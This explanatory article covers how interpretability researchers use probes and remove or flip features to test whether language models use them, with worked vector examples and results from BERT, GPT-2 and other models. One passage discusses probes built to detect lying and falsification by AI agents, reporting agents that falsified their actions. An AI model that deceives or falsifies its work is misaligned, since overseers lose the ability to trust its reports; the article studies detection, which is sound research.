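# Does removing a feature that a probe can read change what a language model predicts?

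## What a probe shows and what removal is meant to test

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could fill a gap in it or come next. To get from the text to the probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers, called vectors. Researchers often study what information the vectors hold by training a probe, a small classifier that takes one of the vectors as input and predicts some property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Probes predict many properties well, but the model may not use the information they read. To test whether it does, researchers remove the property from the vectors, or change its value, and check whether the model's predictions change. The predictions sometimes become much less accurate and sometimes barely change.

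### The vectors inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. In BERT-base, a 2018 Google model used in much of the early work, a vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in BERT-base. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model adds the results of both steps to the incoming vector rather than overwriting it. This means information from an early layer can persist to the end. The model has one vector per token at each layer.

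An output step turns the last vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. BERT takes a whole sentence with a word hidden and predicts that word, while GPT-type models process text from left to right and predict the next token.

To sort out claims about what models represent, Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* divides a model at any given vector into the layers below, which produce the vector from the text, and the layers above, which turn it into a prediction. A probe gives evidence about what the lower layers have put into the vector, but by itself it gives none about what the upper layers do with it.

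### Training a probe and reading its accuracy

If the verb in "The boy with the keys opens the door" is hidden, a model that follows English grammar should prefer "opens" to "open", because the subject is "boy", not the plural noun "keys" that stands closer to the gap. To find out whether the vector at the gap encodes the subject's number, researchers collect many such sentences, label each subject as singular or plural, run the sentences through the model and save the vector at the gap each time. They train the probe on some of these labelled vectors and test it on others, without changing the model.

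A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector h by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant, which gives the score w·h + b. A positive score might mean singular and a negative one plural. The weights w form a direction in the space of vectors, and the probe divides that space in two with a plane at right angles to w. If a property has more than two values, the probe computes one such score for each value and picks the highest.

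A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it computes W₂g(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and g sets every negative number to zero. Because of g, the boundary between singular and plural can bend. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tried MLP probes with one to three hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units each and kept whichever scored best on held-out data.

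Their probe for subject number was right 97.3% of the time. Always answering "singular", without using the vector, would have been right 69.8% of the time, because that share of the subjects in their test sentences was singular. A probe's accuracy means little without this majority-class rate, which varies widely from one property to another. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT and got 93.5% for named-entity labels (person, place and so on) and 76.0% for the grammatical role of each word. The most common label covered 86.1% of the words in the named-entity data but only 11.4% in the grammatical-role data, so the probes beat the majority-class rate by about 7 points for named entities and 65 for grammatical roles.

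Even a probe that beats the majority rate may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and is not a transformer. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict these tags, which a probe can do only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A linear probe and an MLP probe did almost equally well on real parts of speech, at 97.2% and 97.3%, but on the random tags the linear probe reached 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%. When the task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, one MLP probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one. High accuracy from a probe of that kind may be due more to the probe than to the vectors.

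Many researchers prefer linear probes for this reason, though not everyone accepts the argument. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) recommends the strongest probe available, because it treats probing as a way to estimate how much information the vectors carry, and a weak probe gives a poor estimate. It adds that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the original sentence does, so a good enough probe could recover whatever a reader of the sentence could. Calling a property "decodable" therefore means that a particular kind of probe predicts it from the vectors better than a stated baseline does. If a probe fails, it may have been too weak.

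### Decodable, used, needed

Interest in these questions has grown because researchers now propose using probes to detect deception and similar states in AI systems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) covers eight published linear probes for truth, lying or deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every positive case ranks above every negative one. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the threshold was set for 1%.

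The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read vectors from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the researchers replayed the record of the agents' actions through it. Those vectors therefore cannot have caused the falsification. This may not matter for an alarm, because Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter needs only the information to be present. It matters a good deal to anyone who wants to explain why a model deceived, or to stop it by editing out the deceptive state.

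Saying that a property is decodable, that the model uses it, and that the model needs it are three different claims. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the vectors. The model uses the property on a given task if the way the vectors represent it affects the model's output on that task. The model needs the property if it does the task worse without it.

Earlier work often assumed that a model uses the features a probe can decode. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, traces one version of this idea to 2018, when linear probes were thought to find features that the network uses, and complex probes to infer features that it does not. But the probe is trained separately and plays no part in the model's predictions, so even a simple probe's accuracy shows only that the model's vectors correlate with the labels.

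Removal is meant to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. Elazar and colleagues start from the intuition that if a model uses a property for a task, taking the property out of the vectors should make the model worse at the task. They also reason that if removal has little or no effect, one can argue that the property is not a significant part of how the model does the task. The experiments challenge this second inference. Strictly, such a result supports only the conclusion that the model doesn't need the property. A model might use the number of the subject from one part of a vector but be able to do without it because there is a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues also warn against treating unchanged performance as proof that information is unused.

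Early results conflicted. In 2018 Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's vectors slightly. The model got better at sentences designed to test agreement, while its performance on ordinary text changed little. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties, and found that removing one with a high probe score doesn't always hurt the model's performance much. They came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Belinkov discusses the two studies together. They edited different properties in different ways, so each can be right about its own case.

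A recent experiment shows how widely the three claims can diverge, in a setting simple enough for the correct computation to be known in advance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. One linear probe could estimate the nesting depth at each point, with a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Another could estimate, less well, how far apart two brackets sit in the nesting structure. Removing two directions aligned with the distance probe did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing two random directions reduced it by about 20 percentage points on average, so the model relied less on the probe's directions than on most others. Blocking attention to the matching bracket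 instead reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 points.

Sharma and colleagues summarise this by saying that the models encode depth and distance without using them, but the first test established only that the model did not need the probe's directions in the vector from which the researchers removed them. In a follow-up, they removed the directions from the quantities that decide where attention goes, and attention to the correct bracket dropped by between 0.78 and 0.89, from close to 1. The directions therefore evidently do feed into the one step that the model cannot do without.

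These models were tiny, and Sharma and colleagues leave open whether larger ones behave the same way. Some evidence suggests that in models of ordinary size, too, a probe can read information that has little effect on predictions. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), simple linear methods could often recover a concept's parent in a hierarchy from the vectors of Qwen3 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, but the directions involved had only weak control over the words it predicted. Two smaller Llama models scored relatively well on both decoding and control, so the gap should be measured separately for each model.

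### Removal and counterfactual edits

When a model reads "The boy with the keys opens the door" with the verb hidden, removal is meant to erase any information about whether the subject is singular or plural from the vector at the verb's position. A counterfactual edit is meant to make that vector encode "plural", as if the sentence had begun "The boys".

The two edits should have different effects. Suppose the model chooses the verb form using only the subject's number. After a perfect removal, it would have no basis for preferring "opens" to "open", and over many sentences it would be right about half the time. After a perfect counterfactual edit, it would prefer "open" and be wrong almost every time. The second result is easier to interpret, because general damage to a vector can make a model worse but is less likely to make it wrong in one particular, predicted way. It also fits Harding's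 requirement that a vector representing a property must be able to misrepresent it, as well as carry information that the system uses. A counterfactual edit deliberately creates a misrepresentation, like the one that occurs if a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" because a vector represents "waltzes" as a verb and later layers use that vector.

The simplest form of removal takes out one direction. Let w be the direction of a linear probe, scaled to length 1, and h the vector to edit. The edited vector is

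h′ = h − (w·h)w

The number w·h measures how far h extends along w. Multiplying w by that number gives the part of h that lies along w, and subtracting this part leaves the rest of h unchanged. The edited vector h′ has no extent along w, since w·h′ = w·h − (w·h)(w·w) = 0. The probe's score is now b for every sentence, so the probe gives the same answer whatever the subject.

For example, suppose w = (0.6, 0.8) and a singular sentence has the vector h = (2, 1). Then w·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and the edited vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). If a plural sentence has the vector h = (−0.4, −2.2), then w·h = −2, and the edited vector is again (0.8, −0.6). The two original vectors differed only along w, so they are identical after the edit.

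A counterfactual edit can move a vector further along the same direction than removal does. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) push a vector across the probe's plane. With one direction and a plane through the origin, moving the vector to its mirror image means subtracting the part along w twice, which gives h − 2(w·h)w. In the example, (2, 1) becomes (−0.4, −2.2), which is the plural vector. Their edits used eight directions and pushed four times as far as the mirror image.

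In a real model, one projection stops one probe from reading the property, but a second linear probe trained on the edited vectors may well recover it along another direction. An MLP probe may recover it even when no linear probe can. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a new linear probe after each projection and project again, stopping only when the latest probe's accuracy is within one point of the majority rate.

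## How an edited vector is put back into the model

To find out whether an edit matters to a model's predictions, researchers let the model finish its computation from the edited vector. For a sentence such as "The boy with the keys opens the door", with the verb hidden, Canby and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Run the sentence through the model up to layer *l* and take the vector h at the position of the hidden verb.
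2. Edit h to get h′, for example by removing the subject's number.
3. Put h′ in place of h and resume the computation at layer *l* + 1.
4. Compare the resulting word probabilities with those from an ordinary run on the same sentence.

The model's weights stay frozen throughout. If researchers retrained the later layers on edited vectors, those layers could learn to use leftover traces of number, and the experiment would no longer show what the original model uses.

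A frozen model also cannot adapt to a missing property. In other work, engineers remove a protected attribute such as gender from vectors and then train a new classifier on the edited vectors, so the classifier can learn to guess the more common label. Canby and colleagues check their edits with a validation probe, which is trained separately and not used in the editing. After a perfect removal, they expect this probe to give singular and plural equal probability, even though most subjects in their test sentences are singular.

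Elazar and colleagues report two common measures of how much the outputs differ, the change in accuracy and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the KL divergence, divide each word's old probability by its new one, take the logarithm, multiply by the old probability and add up the results for all words. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Unlike accuracy, it also reflects shifts that leave the model's top prediction unchanged.

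### Editing the last layer

If *l* is the last layer, the edited vector goes straight into the model's output step, called the prediction head. No attention step follows the edit, so the head can't get the subject's number from another position. Canby and colleagues used this method to measure how their edits affected BERT's task accuracy, counting an answer as right if BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Without any edit, BERT was right 98.62% of the time.

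*Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the prediction heads of GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2's head has two parts, a normalisation step called LayerNorm and the embedding matrix. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The embedding matrix, which holds one list of weights for each word in the vocabulary, then gives each word a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. BERT's head first passes the vector through an extra layer of weights and a function called GELU, which shrinks negative numbers towards zero. It then applies LayerNorm and the embedding matrix, and adds a separate bias to each word's score.

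The head can also add information. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the bias in the head's LayerNorm makes common words more probable. In BERT-base, the vectors were almost at right angles to this bias before the head added it, so they contained little of that frequency information. Removing word frequency from the last layer's vector would therefore leave much of the influence of frequency on the predictions in place.

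### How much removal changes the margin

Suppose for now that the head consists only of the embedding matrix. The margin (the score for "opens" minus the score for "open") is then d·h, where d is the output weight vector for "opens" minus the one for "open". If these were the only two possible words, a margin of m would give "opens" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Take a vector with two entries, h = (1, 1), where the first entry is the subject's grammatical number (1 for singular, −1 for plural) and the second is something else. Removing number gives h′ = (0, 1). The effect on the prediction depends on d:

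| Output weights d | Margin before | Margin after | Probability of "opens" before | Probability of "opens" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

A probe would read grammatical number equally well in all three cases, because the vector is the same. With d = (0, 2), the output does not depend on number, so removing it changes nothing. With d = (2, 0.5), number accounts for most of the margin, but the second entry also slightly favours "opens", so the model still predicts "opens" after the removal. Accuracy on this sentence is therefore unchanged, although the KL divergence between the predictions before and after removal is 0.24. With d = (2, −0.5), the second entry favours "open", so the prediction changes to "open" when number is removed.

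The general rule follows from the formula for removal. If w is a direction of length 1 and h′ = h − (w·h)w, then

d·h − d·h′ = (d·w)(w·h)

so the margin falls by (d·w)(w·h). The factor w·h is how far the vector extends along the probe's direction, which is what the probe measures. The factor d·w is how strongly the output weights respond to that direction, and the probe's accuracy carries no information about it. If d·w is zero, even a perfect probe has found a direction that makes no difference to this choice of word. If it isn't zero, the answer still flips only when the fall is larger than the original margin. A constant bias on each word's score doesn't affect the size of the fall.

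Removal can leave the answer on one sentence unchanged and still have a large effect across many sentences. With d = (2, 0.5), a plural sentence with h = (−1, 1) has a margin of −1.5, so the model correctly gives "open" a higher probability than "opens". Removal again gives (0, 1), which has a margin of 0.5, so "opens" is now more probable. If the second entry were the same in every sentence, the model would answer "opens" every time after removal. It would be right half the time on a balanced test set, but 69.8% of the time with the mix of subjects that Canby and colleagues used. On that mix, a model that had relied on number for every correct plural answer would lose only about 30 percentage points of accuracy.

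A counterfactual edit has a larger effect than removal. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, multiply the part they subtract by a factor α. Setting α = 1 removes the property, and α = 2 gives the mirror image. In a linear head, the margin falls by α(d·w)(w·h). With d = (2, 0.5), the answer flips once α passes 1.25, so the mirror image changes the answer but removal does not.

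A probe is trained to find a direction along which singular and plural vectors differ, whether or not the output is sensitive to that direction. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) instead looks for directions along which the vectors vary a lot and to which the output is sensitive. In six models, from GPT-2 Small to a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, this method found a single direction for subject–verb number in the vector at the last token. Removing it made agreement worse, and flipping it made the models prefer the wrong verb form.

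### What normalisation does to the rule

Removing part of a vector usually makes its entries less spread out, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and what remains gets bigger. The effect is easiest to see with RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the square root of the average squared entry. This divisor is 1 for (1, 1) and about 0.71 for (0, 1), so (0, 1) is normalised to (0, 1.41). With d = (0, 2), removal now raises the margin from 2 to 2.83 and the probability of "opens" from 0.88 to 0.94, even though the number entry of d is 0. With d = (2, 0.5), the margin after removal is 0.71 instead of 0.5.

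If S is the divisor before the edit and S′ the divisor after it, the new margin is

(S/S′) × (old margin − (d·w)(w·h)/S)

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) derives an equation of the same form for the case where researchers disable an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. The factor S/S′ is always positive, so by itself it can't change which verb form scores higher. It can if the head also adds a bias that favours one form, because the factor does not scale that bias.

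Barez and colleagues treat normalisation as a fixed rescaling, which works well for a fixed input, but an edit changes the input. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from this approximation in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the output with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, then compared the estimate with the true effect. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model they had retrained to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero. The 49% figure is for whole attention heads, so the error for a single probe direction could be much smaller or larger. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that affect the output mostly by changing the divisor.

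Researchers can separate the direct effect of an edit from the effect of LayerNorm's rescaling by recording the divisors from an ordinary run and reusing them in the edited run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for every LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small. Any difference between edited runs with and without frozen divisors comes from rescaling. Freezing the divisors is not enough in BERT, because GELU makes the relation between vector and score nonlinear before LayerNorm is applied. The margin rule is exact only for the vector that is multiplied by the embedding matrix.

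### Editing an earlier layer

A vector edited in a middle layer still passes through later attention and feed-forward steps, so no fixed d describes how the output responds to it. Attention can also bypass an edit made at only one position, because the attention step at layer *l* + 1 reads the vectors at all the positions available to it, and the unedited ones still hold whatever earlier layers put into them.

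Attention does carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb's position. Sharma and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on simple agreement sentences and blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject in the second layer. Accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance, in three of the four training runs they describe. In the fourth, some of the information had already reached the verb's position in the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they blocked attention to the subject in both layers.

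*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) finds that one attention head in layer 13 of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, carries number from the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. If most of the information about number moves through that head, an edit at the subject must be made before layer 13 to affect the prediction. An edit at the prediction position must be made after the head has acted, because otherwise the head brings in number from the unedited subject.

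Hao and Linzen show how much the choice of position and layer can alter a result. They made counterfactual edits to BERT with α = 5 along eight directions, using sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy". Before any edit, BERT chose the right verb form 91.7% of the time. When they edited every position at layer 8, it chose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. When they edited only the subject's position at that layer, it chose the right form 57.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

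The difference came from sentences with a second clue to the subject's number. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular. Editing the subject alone had no effect on such sentences, and neither did editing both the subject and "admires", so number had by then spread to other positions too. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", "author" is the only clue, and editing it in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. An experimenter who edited only one position in sentences of the first type might have concluded that BERT doesn't use number.

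Layers 10 to 12 produced a different false negative, because even editing every position had no effect. Hao and Linzen suspected that the problem was the directions, which they had learned from vectors at the subject's position. When they learned new directions from the main verb's position and edited there, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. BERT had still been using number, at another position and along directions that the original probes had missed.

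Switching off attention can show in advance whether the model could get around an edit by retrieving a copy of the removed information from another position. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) switched off all attention steps from a chosen layer onwards while the model added three-digit numbers. Accuracy collapsed if the cut started at layer 16 or earlier, but barely changed if it started at layer 17 or later. By then, the last token's vector contained everything the model needed. So if editing that vector after layer 16 doesn't change the model's answer, a copy at another position can't be the reason.

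Researchers must also choose between editing one layer and editing them all. After an edit at a single layer, later layers may rebuild the property from the information that remains. Editing every layer makes that harder but adds to the damage. Each edit also changes the vectors that reach the next layer, so directions that probes learned from unedited vectors may no longer fit there. Even an edit at "all positions" can skip some tokens. When Elazar and colleagues edited middle layers of BERT, they left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so later layers could still use information from those tokens.

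### Vectors the model never produces

In the two-entry example, ordinary vectors have a first entry of 1 or −1, and removal sets it to 0. In a real model, the singular and plural vectors are more spread out and a few may fall near the middle, but removal moves all of them there. The later layers learned to process the vectors that occur during training, and that training doesn't determine what they should do with others.

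A counterfactual edit can be checked against a vector from a real sentence. If the edit turns "The boy with the keys" into a plural, researchers can run "The boys with the keys" through the model and compare the resulting vector with the edited one. Removing the number feature can't be checked this way, because the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural. The closest case is "the sheep", whose form leaves the number open. But the model has learned from its training text which verbs tend to follow such nouns, and its vector for "the sheep" may not lie midway between a singular and a plural one.

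A vector can be abnormal even if each of its entries is within its usual range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* for edits that combine entries from two natural vectors. Suppose the natural vectors for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin, and two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the first entry of (r, 0) with the second entry of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also reports tests of three widely used methods on language models, all of which produced vectors distributed differently from the natural ones.

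This is harmless if the unusual part of the vector has no effect on later computation, as when d·w = 0 in the example above. It is a problem if the edit triggers a computation that never occurs in normal use, which they call a hidden pathway. Their smallest example is a network with three units that answers "A" whenever the units' total is positive. Natural members of class A activate the first or the second unit, and members of class B activate none. They added the average difference between the classes to a class B vector. The network then answered "A", as intended, but only because the edit had activated the third unit, which no natural input activates. The result therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

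In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four real language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, to study the problem. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which edits depended on them. Measuring how far an edited vector lies from its nearest natural neighbour detected such edits little better than chance at most, with scores of 0.20 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In many cases the misleading edits were closer to natural vectors than the genuine ones were.

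In the original models, without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods relied on neurons being outside their normal range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on planted pathways using out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that depended on unusual combinations of normal values. The 0.8% figure also doesn't carry over to removals, because all the edits tried to change one value into another and the check applied only to those that produced the intended answer, which a removal doesn't have.

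Studies that remove a property usually include a random control. Elazar and colleagues, for example, remove the same number of randomly chosen directions. If that hurts the model as much as removing the property does, general damage could explain the result. But edits along the same number of directions can disturb the model by different amounts. When Hao and Linzen edited words other than nouns and verbs along their eight number directions, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Editing along eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8 on average. One possible reason is that the vectors for such words barely extend along the number directions, so w·h is small and the edit hardly moves them. A fairer control would also match how far each edit moves the vector.

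## Classifiers trained on tasks that do not need the feature

Researchers don't know in advance whether a large language model uses a subject's grammatical number to predict a verb, so they can't check a removal experiment against a known answer. Some have therefore trained classifiers on data in which a chosen property can't help with the task. Probes can sometimes still read the property from these classifiers' vectors, so a property can be decodable without being needed. Removing the property also sometimes makes a classifier worse, in which case the edit must have damaged something else.

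### Reading a property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, used natural language inference, a task in which a classifier gets a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The standard training set, MultiNLI, has 392,702 pairs. They kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense was the same in every example and couldn't help to tell entailment from contradiction. They built two similar sets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

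The networks were older than transformers. One simply added up the word vectors of a sentence, and three were BiLSTMs, which process a sentence word by word in both directions. After training, Ravichander and colleagues froze each network and trained an MLP probe on its sentence vectors. The probing data were balanced, so guessing would give 50%, and the key words in the test set did not occur in the probe's training set, so memorising them would not help. For the BiLSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence, the probe was right this often:

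| Property | Property varied in the task data | Property constant in the task data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across all four networks and three properties, making the property useless for the task never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 percentage points. On test pairs with the property held constant, the networks that had trained on such pairs also did better at the task than the comparison networks in 11 of 12 cases.

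The filtering relied on an automatic parser to assign tenses and numbers. This procedure matched the labels in the probing data only 88% to 89% of the time, so some pairs with the wrong tense probably got through. An artificial task in the same paper avoids this problem. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a letter c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings, so c carried no information about the answer. The trained BiLSTM got every held-out pair right. A probe could still tell with 90.3% accuracy whether a string contained c, compared with 50.2% for always guessing the more common answer.

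Probes detected c less well in networks with fewer hidden units, even though those networks did the task equally well. Spare capacity may therefore be part of the reason networks keep information they don't need. Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove the information during training, by adding a second classifier that tried to detect c and rewarding the network when that classifier failed. In one run the classifier's accuracy fell to 47.8%, roughly chance, but a new probe trained afterwards detected c 95.3% of the time. An edit can make the classifier that guided it fail without removing the information, so a validation probe has to be trained separately.

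### How an unneeded property gets into the vectors

Some of the information the probe read came from the input word vectors. The inference networks started from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the averaging BiLSTM's probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number. So most of what the probe had read about tense came from the GloVe training. Some information remained without that training, and again it made little difference whether the property was useful for the task.

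A network can pass on such information without any training. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a BiLSTM with random weights, and a linear probe on its output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. That was less than a percentage point below the probe's accuracy on the first layer of the trained model.

Modern language models make it harder to call a property unneeded, because they learn to predict all kinds of text and almost any property helps with some of it. For example, a model needs the subject's number to choose a verb form, but usually not to judge whether a review is positive. The result of a removal experiment therefore applies only to the task on which the output was measured.

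The other source is correlation. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict the part of speech from a vector that identifies the word, even if the model doesn't represent parts of speech separately.

### What random labels show about a probe

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks use random labels to measure how far a probe can get in this way. For part-of-speech tagging, they drew each word's tag at random from the 45 real ones, in proportion to how common each tag is, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. For the task of finding the word on which another depends, they gave each word one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

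Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. For parts of speech, selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Later work on edits uses the term to mean something else.

Most of the MLP's capacity was unnecessary for predicting real tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags, but by 12.2 points on random ones. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, didn't help. The MLP also often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picked up signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself, in which case it partly constructed the category it reported.

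*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that control tasks do not resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the vectors contribute nothing to success on random labels. Its prompt-based method scored 74.5% on random tags. By that measure, the method would be the least selective of those tested, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

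Hewitt and Liang's figures support this second objection. A linear probe scored about 6 points lower on random tags when it read ELMo's second layer instead of the first, so the score depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the vectors, as well as on the probe itself. The gap between scores on real and random tags is therefore a poor measure of the probe alone, but it is still useful for comparing layers. The first layer scored slightly higher on real parts of speech, which may be because the word is easier to identify there.

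Researchers can also design a control for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in a vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their counterparts trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

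### Why a probe puts weight on the wrong feature

A shortcut can inflate a probe's accuracy, but it does more harm when researchers edit along the probe's direction. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. This can happen because common training methods, if run for long enough on data that a plane can separate, tend towards the plane farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Tilting the plane towards a correlated feature can increase that distance.

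Their example is a classifier that predicts a person's profession, from which someone wants to remove gender. Suppose a vector has two entries, the first for profession and the second for gender. In the probe's training data, the vectors for one gender are (3, 4), (3, 9) and (−3, 9), and those for the other are (−3, −4), (−3, −9) and (3, −9). The sign of the second entry always gives the gender. If a probe used only this entry, the examples nearest its dividing line, (3, 4) and (−3, −4), would be at a distance of 4. A probe with the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) also classifies every example correctly, but its nearest examples are at a distance of 5. Training favours the probe with the larger distance, even though that probe partly detects profession.

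Removing w from the vectors, with the same formula as before, gives:

| Original vector | w·h | Vector after removal | Effect on the profession entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (0, 0) | Erased |
| (3, 9) | 9 | (−2.4, 1.8) | Reversed |
| (3, −9) | −5.4 | (6.24, −4.68) | Doubled |

Before the edit, a frozen classifier that uses only the first entry was unaffected by gender. After the edit, it gives opposite answers for (3, 9) and (3, −9), which differ only in gender. The edit made a fair classifier unfair, and it left the gender entry in two of the three vectors.

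Kumar and colleagues show that this happens whenever the correlated feature separates the examples nearest to the correct plane, even if it fails on all the others. Further projections can't undo the mixing, and can eventually shrink the vectors towards zero. In the extreme case, the first probe relies only on the correlated feature, so the first projection damages that feature and leaves the target untouched. The proof assumes that the two features occupy separate entries, which favours the probe, but real vectors usually don't separate features so cleanly.

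### Removing a property from a classifier that never used it

To test this on real text, Kumar and colleagues needed classifiers that they knew did not use the property. Like Ravichander and colleagues, they trained on data in which the property had only one value. One classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, predicted whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise. In MultiNLI, words such as "nobody" and "never" are more common in contradictions, so a classifier might learn to rely on them. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained this one only on examples without negation words. Two other classifiers used tweets. One detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the property to remove was the author's gender. The other predicted sentiment, and the property was race.

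Kumar and colleagues then froze RoBERTa and the classifier and removed the property by repeated projection. They varied how strongly the property correlated with the task in the probe's training data. They measured this correlation with κ, the share of examples in which the property label matches the task label. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation, and a κ of 1 means the labels always match.

Since the classifiers did not use the property, a correct removal would have left their accuracy unchanged. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance (50%) at every κ tested except 0.5. On the two Twitter tasks, it ended below 60%. Anyone applying Elazar and colleagues' reasoning to these drops would have concluded that the classifiers relied on negation, gender or race.

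The exception at κ = 0.5 works as a control. If the amount of editing alone had ruined the MultiNLI classifier, it should have done so there too. The results were less clear on another, artificial task, where the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen" and the property to remove was sentence length. After 20 projections, accuracy had dropped to chance even without a correlation, so general damage must account for some of the drop, though accuracy dropped faster when the correlation was stronger.

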